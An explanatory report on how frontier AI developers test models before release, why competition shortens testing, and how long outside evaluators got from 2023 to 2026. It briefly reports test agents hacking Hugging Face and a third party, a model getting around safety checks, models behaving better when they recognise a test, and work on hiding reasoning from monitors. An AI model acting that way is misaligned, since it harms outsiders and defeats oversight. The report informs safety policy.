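# Release speed and safety testing time in AI development

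## What happens between training an AI model and releasing it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build them, and most sell access through chatbots, coding tools and other products. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. This is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. Testing delays the release, which is a disadvantage because these companies are racing to bring out better models than their rivals.

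OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a useful example because the company published three notes on its progress in the month before. Astra was an unusually alarming model, and routine releases are less dramatic, but the work happens in much the same order.

### Training, and first use inside the company

Developers train a model in two broad stages. Pretraining fits it to a vast body of text, and post-training turns it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards successful attempts. Engineers save copies of the model during training, known as snapshots or checkpoints, and testing starts on those. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement on the release candidates and on the trend during training. It also keeps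 a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

Developers often use a new model in-house before releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, sometimes with access to the company's own systems. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold it back for a 24-hour review first, which it had not done with any earlier model. Staff got access on 24 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra also had to pass tests of its behaviour, and then spend a period in restricted use, before staff could use it widely as a coding agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools).

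The gate exists because a model can do damage before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which an outside testing company set up its test wrongly and a model still in development reached the internet and hacked a third party, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A badly prepared test can therefore cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

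### Measuring what the model can do

Evaluations can be fast or slow. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, the fast ones are automated tests used as proxies for dangers that nobody can measure directly. The slow ones, called deep dives, include laboratory studies and attacks on the model by human experts.

One of Astra's fast tests had 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Astra answered 56% of them fully correctly. OpenAI's warning threshold was 31%, roughly the score of a virologist who outperformed 80% of the others tested. A high score shows that the model has knowledge that would-be weapon makers usually lack, but OpenAI needs further argument to establish whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

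A low score can also mislead, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Doing so is called elicitation, and testers may vary the instructions, give the model tools, allow more attempts, or use the helpful-only version. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound, since a determined user may later find a better method. Astra scored 63% on a test of hands-on biological know-how, well below the warning line of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer as a precaution, the score rose to 90%.

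OpenAI's hacking tests of Astra show why slow work is still necessary. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in its training data, so staff built a second test from flaws made public only recently. The company's security experts then had Astra attack a real, well-protected browser without hints. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. They had the model try again on the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

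External evaluators, who work outside the developer, check some of this work. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts had. The two findings probably differ because the targets and set-up were different, which is a good reason to have more than one tester. What external evaluators can find also depends on their evaluation window, the days or weeks they have with the model before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether Astra could hide its reasoning from monitoring software, and noted that a lack of time had limited the depth of its analysis.

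### Thresholds and repairs

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which safeguards a model must have, based on its abilities measured in testing. A release threshold is the level of ability or risk at which those rules require more safeguards or forbid release. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Hacking ability is Critical if a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal.

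These thresholds cover "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI also tests for failures far below that level, such as a chatbot responding badly to a suicidal teenager, but no threshold in the framework covers them. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

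On the night of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for hacking. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was halting any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, its first pause of this kind.

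Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find ways it can be misused or fail. Much of it involves searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help its developer trained it to refuse. When red-teamers find one, the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, checks that the old attack no longer works, and has the red-teamers try again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

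### The decision to release

The developer normally decides for itself whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation after reading one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive or someone they name then decides, and may do so without the group. The company's board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it and can delay a major release until safety concerns are addressed, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement of risk. At both companies, the people who weigh the evidence day to day work for the firm that wants to sell the model.

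Developers can restrict who uses a released model and what they can use it for. A public release is open to anyone who signs up, while in a limited release the developer chooses the customers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, although its safety framework did not require that restriction. Developers can also combine the two approaches. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model. The public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and computer security, while vetted users get Mythos, which has fewer. OpenAI similarly released Astra to the public but at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

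When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's parameters. Anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. Testers of such a model have to consider what other people might achieve by retraining it.

### After the release

When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release and later revised it. Six days after release, it added a warning that finding no failures in its behaviour tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. On 22 September, when people had been using Astra for nearly three weeks, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests, which it had run with the wrong configuration.

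Monitoring picks up some of what testing missed. OpenAI runs software that reads Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and stops tasks that look unauthorised, although this sometimes interrupts legitimate work. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the version used during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to run. Users, regulators and the press also report problems. OpenAI prefers to rely on this stage for some risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, describes campaigns to manipulate public opinion as easier to deal with through monitoring than through tests before release. That may well be right, but the first evidence of such a campaign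 then comes from real people.

### Which steps can go faster

Twenty-seven days passed between OpenAI's first announcement about Astra's hacking ability and the release. Could more money have made it fewer?

Developers can finish automated tests faster by using more computers, because the questions don't depend on one another and can run at the same time. OpenAI gave its more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with occasional in-depth evaluations to check them. Extra staff speed up work that can be divided, such as searching for jailbreaks, and AI models now do part of that search.

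A laboratory study of whether a model helps novices is harder to speed up, because people have to learn the techniques and cells have to grow. OpenAI did not wait for one with Astra. It assumed the model had reached the High level in biology based on written tests, and added that laboratory studies might later change the conclusion. A developer can often save time by assuming the worst and applying the safeguards for it, provided those safeguards already exist. The safeguards for Critical hacking ability were missing or incomplete, and building and testing them delayed Astra.

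Rare failures also take many responses to find. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1, monitoring software caught it getting around safety checks in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses examined. If a fault turns up once in 10,000 responses, a tester needs about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer can wait for staff to generate that many or, much more quickly, simulate them. OpenAI, for example, ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges in its results.

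Some safety work also has to happen in sequence, because developers can't test a fix until they have made it, and a fix can make earlier test results out of date. For example, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more, which changed what the biology ability tests measured. A later snapshot may have abilities that an earlier one lacked, and a filter that stops one attack may make another possible. A model that was safe enough in a chat window may not be safe enough once it can send email and spend money. OpenAI's governance framework lists further training, new connections to other systems and serious incidents among the events that can undermine an earlier assessment.

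Developers can't repeat every test after every change and still release a model, so they run lighter checks on updated versions and otherwise rely on results from earlier ones. They have to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to decide that more of it does.

### Who gains from a week

Economists use the term "external cost" for harm that falls on people other than the one whose decision caused it. A driver who speeds down a residential street because they are late for work gets all the time saved, while people crossing the road bear much of the danger. Fines and damages exist partly to make the driver consider that danger before setting off, which economists call internalising the cost.

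Cutting a week from a frontier model's testing also divides the gains and risks between different people, though less neatly. The developer gains a week of sales and a week on its rivals. Customers gain too, and some have urgent uses for the model. The ability that makes Astra dangerous also helps defenders find flaws in their software before attackers do. The developer bears part of the risk, since a bad failure can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But the agents in OpenAI's hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. So for any week a developer saves, one has to ask who gains, who bears the risk, and, if those are different people, what would make the developer treat the risk as its own.

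## Why would a developer that wants safe products still cut testing short?

A developer can want its products to be safe and still release them earlier than its own testers would like. Even when everyone acts in good faith, this can happen simply because part of the harm falls on other people or because a rival is close behind. The effect of a rival is easier to see after considering a company that has none.

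### One firm choosing a release date

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished training a model and must decide how many weeks, T, to test it. If it released the model untested, a serious accident costing H dollars would happen with probability p, so the expected harm is pH. Suppose each week of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining danger. After T weeks, the expected harm is then

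pH · exp(−λT)

where λ (lambda) measures how quickly testing works. At λ = 0.25, each week removes about 22% of the remaining danger.

The developer bears only a share of the harm, α (alpha), through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business. Each week of delay also costs it v dollars. Its total cost is α · pH · exp(−λT) + vT, which is lowest when one more week of testing would save the developer exactly what the week costs:

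T = (1/λ) · ln(λαpH / v)

If pH is $400 million (for example, a 4% chance of a $10 billion accident) and v is $5 million, a developer that bore all the harm (α = 1) would test for about 12 weeks, while one that bore a tenth of it (α = 0.1) would test for 2.8 weeks.

The remaining expected harm is $20 million after 12 weeks of testing and $200 million after 2.8 weeks. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm and tests for 2.8 weeks therefore expects to lose $20 million, the same as a developer that bears all of it and tests for 12 weeks. Judged only by their own expected losses, the two have been equally careful. The shorter testing period also saves about $46 million in delay costs, but it adds $180 million in expected harm.

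Wanting safe products does lengthen testing. A company whose managers strongly want to avoid hurting strangers acts as if α were higher than its legal and commercial exposure alone would make it. If the managers count half of all the harm as their own, T rises to 9.2 weeks.

More testing isn't always better, though. Users also lose something while they wait, and a decision made for everyone's benefit would count that. If their loss raises the weekly cost of delay from $5 million to $20 million, the best T at α = 1 falls from 12 weeks to 6.4. The developer that stopped after 2.8 weeks still stopped too early, but by less than four weeks instead of nine. (How much users really lose by waiting is a separate question, and for some products the answer may be a lot.)

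The formula leaves out some things that matter. A developer doesn't know p or H when it starts testing, and it tests largely to find out. Alarming early results raise its estimate of pH and therefore T, which is roughly what happened with Astra. Danger also doesn't fall smoothly, because a laboratory study may reveal nothing until the day it ends. Finally, λ can change. If better tools doubled the speed of testing, the developer with α = 0.1 would still test for 2.8 weeks, but the remaining harm would be $100 million instead of $200 million.

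### What a rival does to the cost of a week

Suppose the new model will bring in an extra $50 million a week for a year, or $2.6 billion in total, before the developer replaces it. With no rivals, the year starts whenever the developer releases the model, so a week's delay only postpones the income. If the company's cost of capital is 10% a year, that delay costs it $5 million, which is the v used above.

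Now suppose a rival will bring out a better model on a fixed date, and the extra income will stop that day. A week's delay no longer postpones a week of income but destroys it, and v is $50 million. In practice the rival might take only some of the customers, so v could fall anywhere in between. The formula then gives these testing times, in weeks:

| Cost of a week's delay (v) | Developer counts all the harm | Counts half | Counts a tenth |
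|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 12.0 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| $10 million | 9.2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| $20 million | 6.4 | 3.7 | 0 |
| $50 million | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

Developers would still do some testing where the table shows zero, because customers won't buy a model that doesn't work, and laws and public promises require a minimum. But each doubling of v cuts planned testing by 2.8 weeks, whatever the developer's α. That is about a quarter of a 12-week plan and all of a 2.8-week plan. The company in the middle column, which counts half of all the harm as its own, goes from nine weeks to none even though no one there cares less about safety.

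Most of the $50 million is not a loss to the world, because customers who would have bought from the developer buy from its faster rival instead, and they may get a better model. The rival has therefore made delay much more expensive for the developer but hardly more expensive for everyone else.

A rival can also make testing seem less useful. If another company is about to release a model with the same dangerous ability, a developer prevents less harm by holding its own model back. This argument is sometimes true, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to release. But both companies can use it at once, each pointing to the other. The one-firm formula doesn't cover this case, because what a company gains or loses from another week of testing now depends on what the other company decides.

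### A race for a single prize

Game theory is the study of decisions like this, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) looked for the Nash equilibrium of a race to build the first transformative AI.

In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's own safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and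 at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with watching a rival win, is worth s · e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team wins. The two sides balance when

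s = µ / (en)

unless µ is larger than en, in which case every team chooses full safety. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger µ raises it, because cutting corners gains a team little when skill decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows its own capability and the case in which everyone knows everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

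| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility generally make the race more dangerous, as expected. Less obviously, more information also tends to increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a team that knows its rival is just behind can't be careful without risking its lead, while a team that knows nothing plans for the average case. But when enmity and µ are both low, the race can be safer if everyone knows everyone's capability than if each team knows only its own. And when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

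AI developers publish test scores with most releases, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column than to the left. But those scores measure what a rival's model can do, not how careful the rival is. The race model leaves out uncertainty about how careful rivals are, and a developer that wrongly believed its rivals were skipping tests might needlessly skip its own. Publishing safety work could therefore reduce the pressure to cut testing, even if publishing capability scores increases it.

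In this model, the winning team loses everything it won if there is a disaster, so it cannot pass the disaster on to anyone else. Teams still cut safety because losing the race is also bad for them, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. A low α is therefore not the only possible reason for cutting safety. If a company believes that coming second means ruin, making it pay for accidents may not be enough to slow it down.

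### A race in many rounds

Developers release a model, sell it, and start on the next, rather than racing once for a single prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a theoretical race that allows for income along the way.

In this model, two developers need to complete W steps to win a large prize, B, and they share a smaller benefit at every step. Safe development costs something and goes at speed 1, while unsafe development is free and goes at a higher speed, s (not the safety level s above). A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out its gains. Others may also find out about unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing from that step.

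Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tended to copy whoever was earning more, rather than assuming that developers calculate the best strategy. Some were always safe, some always unsafe, and some started safe and then copied their opponent's last move.

When the prize is much bigger than the income along the way, the result takes only a few lines of algebra. Two safe developers finish together and get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but they finish s times sooner, so their income per step is s times as high if no setback occurs. Both are better off being safe when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which means

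p_r > 1 − 1/s

That is the condition for safety to be best for both of them. The condition for safety to spread is stricter, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer is as likely to meet one kind as the other. A safe developer gets half the prize against its own kind and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against its own kind, in both cases multiplied by s(1 − p_r). Safety does better only when

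p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the two conditions give 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is between those figures, unsafe development takes over, even though both developers would be better off if both were safe. Even if unsafe development were only 10% faster, the range would still be wide, from 9% to 70%, because in this model any lead wins the whole prize.

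Adding more developers widens the band further, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. But in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, developers tend to be safe, even when the risk is low and they would earn more by being less careful. Han and colleagues concluded that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that situation.

That advice considers only the developers, because "social welfare" in this model means their average payoff. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts several parties, but those parties are all in the race. The model includes no bystanders like Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into. Its finding that unsafe development is best below a risk of 33% therefore applies only to what is best for the developers. Once outsiders can be hurt, safety becomes worthwhile at much lower risks.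 The useful result is that the band exists, since the percentages are no guide to how dangerous a real release would have to be.

How common unsafe development is also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues ran the same race on networks where players compete only with their neighbours. Almost nothing changed on a regular grid, but unsafe development became much rarer on networks where a few players have very many connections and most have few. The few companies building frontier models nearly all compete with one another, so the original version of the race probably fits them better.

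### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game for money. They recruited 471 people online, paired them, and told each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6.

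After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would make them lose everything they had earned in the game. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

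Under these rules, the expected length of a game was nine rounds, and the games people played averaged 9.6. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So in the two riskier groups, pairs had a lot to gain by both staying safe. But a player could do better still by being slightly less careful than the other. Against someone who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that single choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player could expect about 99 points.

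The main analysis covers the choices 338 people made from the second round onward. People in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, compared with 56% in each of the other two groups.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. They added a group with a maximum risk of 10% later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model had predicted. The difference between that group and the other two was barely statistically significant.

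The researchers also did exploratory analysis, looking for patterns they hadn't committed to testing. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

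The finding about position is the weaker of the two, despite the paper's title. It was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The effect also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The effect of the opponent's last move is more convincing, though it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance. Both effects are worth testing again in an experiment designed for the purpose.

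A game like this can show only so much about companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much competition adds to risk-taking. No outsider could get hurt. The players were anonymous strangers competing for £2, with no customers to lose and no engineers who might object, while a company's decision passes through many people. The game does show that people will choose the risky option more than half the time under these incentives, even when a setback is likely to make them lose everything. It also gives some support to the theoretical models' assumption that people respond to others' carelessness by being careless themselves.

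*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played the game. Over the first five rounds, seven models chose Unsafe at rates ranging from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In models that the researchers tested with different instructions, describing the company's executive as very risk-seeking rather than very cautious raised the rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. When the researchers checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are also exploratory, and they suggest that language models are a poor substitute for studying real executives.

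The evidence about real developers is mostly expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts rated competition between developers or states among the most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes. When the experts imagined that governments and companies had taken practical precautions, they no longer gave competition more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, though they still gave some other risks more than that.

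### What a week was worth in 2026

The invented developer above lost between $5 million and $50 million for each week of delay. Real figures are hard to find, but Anthropic's stock-market listing gives an idea of the scale. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), the company's revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter. Revenue in that quarter averaged about $880 million a week.

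A company keeps selling its old models while it tests a new one, so v counts only the income that the new model would add or keep from going to a rival, rather than all weekly revenue. If a week's delay cost Anthropic 1% of its weekly revenue, v would be about $9 million. At 5%, it would be $44 million. Outsiders can't tell which is closer, and the company may not know either.

Investors have paid prices that assume that growth will continue. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 IPO at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, with shares priced above the range it had first proposed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). By the time the offering closed, the company had sold about $93.5 billion of shares, and a separate private sale brought the total to about $119.5 billion. The valuation was still below an earlier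 expectation of $2 trillion, and OpenAI had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A company whose investors expect growth has a reason not to tell them that its next model will be late.

Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep improving their models to justify such valuations. The industry also has to recover its investment. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Meanwhile, customers can switch to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. These cheaper rivals have the same effect as the fixed date in the example above. If an open-weight model that is nearly as good will arrive in six months, a developer has six months to charge a high price,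 and each week of testing before release shortens that period.

A listing may also encourage more testing, because a company worth $1.5 trillion has far more to lose from a disaster than a start-up does, and more money to pay for the damage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about safety risks, along with its huge computing costs and fierce competition from OpenAI. In the formula, going public probably raises both α and v. It is unclear which effect is larger, although delaying a model costs money immediately, while a disaster may never happen.

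Developers may also overestimate what they gain by being early. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, point out that companies often do better by entering a market late, because they can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulations. They present the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If the real advantage is small, so is v, and developers have less reason to hurry. But developers set release dates according to what they believe, so a mistaken belief that they are in a race shortens testing as much as a correct one.

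### When safety wins customers and staff

The discussion so far has covered only the costs of safety, but companies in most industries also benefit from it. This is the main objection to the idea that competition must lead to careless releases. Customers pay more for products they trust. A company that hurts people loses its reputation, and skilled staff may not want to work there. If these effects are strong enough, companies will compete on safety as they do on price.

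Askell and colleagues accept that companies have good reason to make products safe if customers know and care how safe each product is, and if the companies bear the consequences of failure. Competition between such companies can be good for the public even when it is bad for the companies, as in a price war. Competition does damage when third parties are harmed and nobody holds the company responsible.

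Askell and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies, which also gain a great deal from releasing products early but generally don't race each other to the bottom on safety. In their view, the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. So competition doesn't have to ruin testing. Its effect depends on how far a company can cut testing before the cuts hurt its own business.

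The pressure on AI companies to make their products safe is probably weaker than in other industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complicated model is, and waiting for accidents to find out is dangerous when an accident could be very large. Developers may also misjudge the risks. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and some of it, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, is so widespread that no single company will be held liable for it.

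Askell and colleagues therefore ask when companies would agree to be careful together while still competing in other ways. Much depends on trust, as the experiment's payoffs show. If each player in the 60% group had to choose Safe or Unsafe once and keep that choice for nine rounds, two Safe players would expect 59 points each and two Unsafe players 27 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player would expect 49 and the Safe player 5. Safe would then be the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is at least 68% likely to choose it too. In the 90% group, where an Unsafe player can expect much less, that threshold falls to 3%.

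Companies that don't trust each other can still be careful if the payoffs are right. Askell and colleagues list four payoff changes that encourage care: companies gain more when all of them are careful, lose more when none are, lose less by being the only careful one, or gain less by being the only careless one. Fines and liability mainly reduce the gains from carelessness. Whether they could work for AI is discussed later.

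In practice, a company doesn't have to make one choice and keep to it. It can cut a few days from one test and see whether anyone notices, like the player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies can be more or less careful, and that they may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping to an agreement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about what one company can do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. Its good practices also attract people its rivals want to hire. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why.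 He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is plausible, and few people are better placed to see it. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's strategy, without figures or named examples of rivals that changed course. He also doesn't claim that the race to the top has replaced the commercial race to the bottom, which he calls "very real". He admits that setting a good example works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field, because it gives rivals a reason to hurry.

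These rewards also depend on what outsiders can see. A job candidate can tell a rival that they preferred Anthropic because it lets outside evaluators work inside the company or because it publishes long reports on risk. A candidate or customer would find it much harder to learn that a test planned for six weeks took two, or that the testers ran out of time to try one more method. Unless developers publish such details, concern for their reputation gives them little reason to keep testing for the last few weeks before a release.

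## How much time do safety evaluations get, and how much do they need?

System cards and evaluators' reports sometimes give the amount of time outside testers had to evaluate a model. These figures are the best public record of how testing time has changed, but they cover only part of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, and developers rarely disclose how long their own staff spent on evaluations.

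### Evaluation windows from 2023 to 2026

A few evaluators appear repeatedly in these records. METR measures how well models can work on their own, especially on AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio tests for biological dangers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an American counterpart, CAISI.

Most of the figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled that list from public documents, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so it may contain errors. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 come from the developers' system cards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UK AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

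| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release | Access and version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About six months in total | Individual access times not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Queries and answers only; a February snapshot |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 10 weeks in total | Several snapshots, at different stages of training |
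| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier snapshot |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release | Began with a pre-release snapshot |
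| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo, UK AISI | Under a week each | UK AISI had an early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Began with a pre-release snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Not stated |
| | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
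| | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| | Apollo | Under 12 days; no formal assessment | Two snapshots |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release snapshots |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Near-final version; fast access with visible reasoning for 2 of the days |
| | UK AISI | "Limited", length not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Visible reasoning; version not stated |
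| | UK AISI | None | None |

Some of these figures count the days a tester could use the model, while others count the days of actual work. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover a whole programme, in which different people may have taken part at different times. The list also leaves out the many models whose developers didn't disclose a duration, and their testing periods may have been longer or shorter.

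Testing time for outside evaluators changed unevenly after 2024, with no steady decline. METR's time to test OpenAI's models grew from about a week to three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two. Its time with Anthropic's models grew from about one week to two. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from 8 days to 3 working days, then to none. A developer can give one evaluator generous time and rush another, so a single testing period is weak evidence about the company's testing as a whole.

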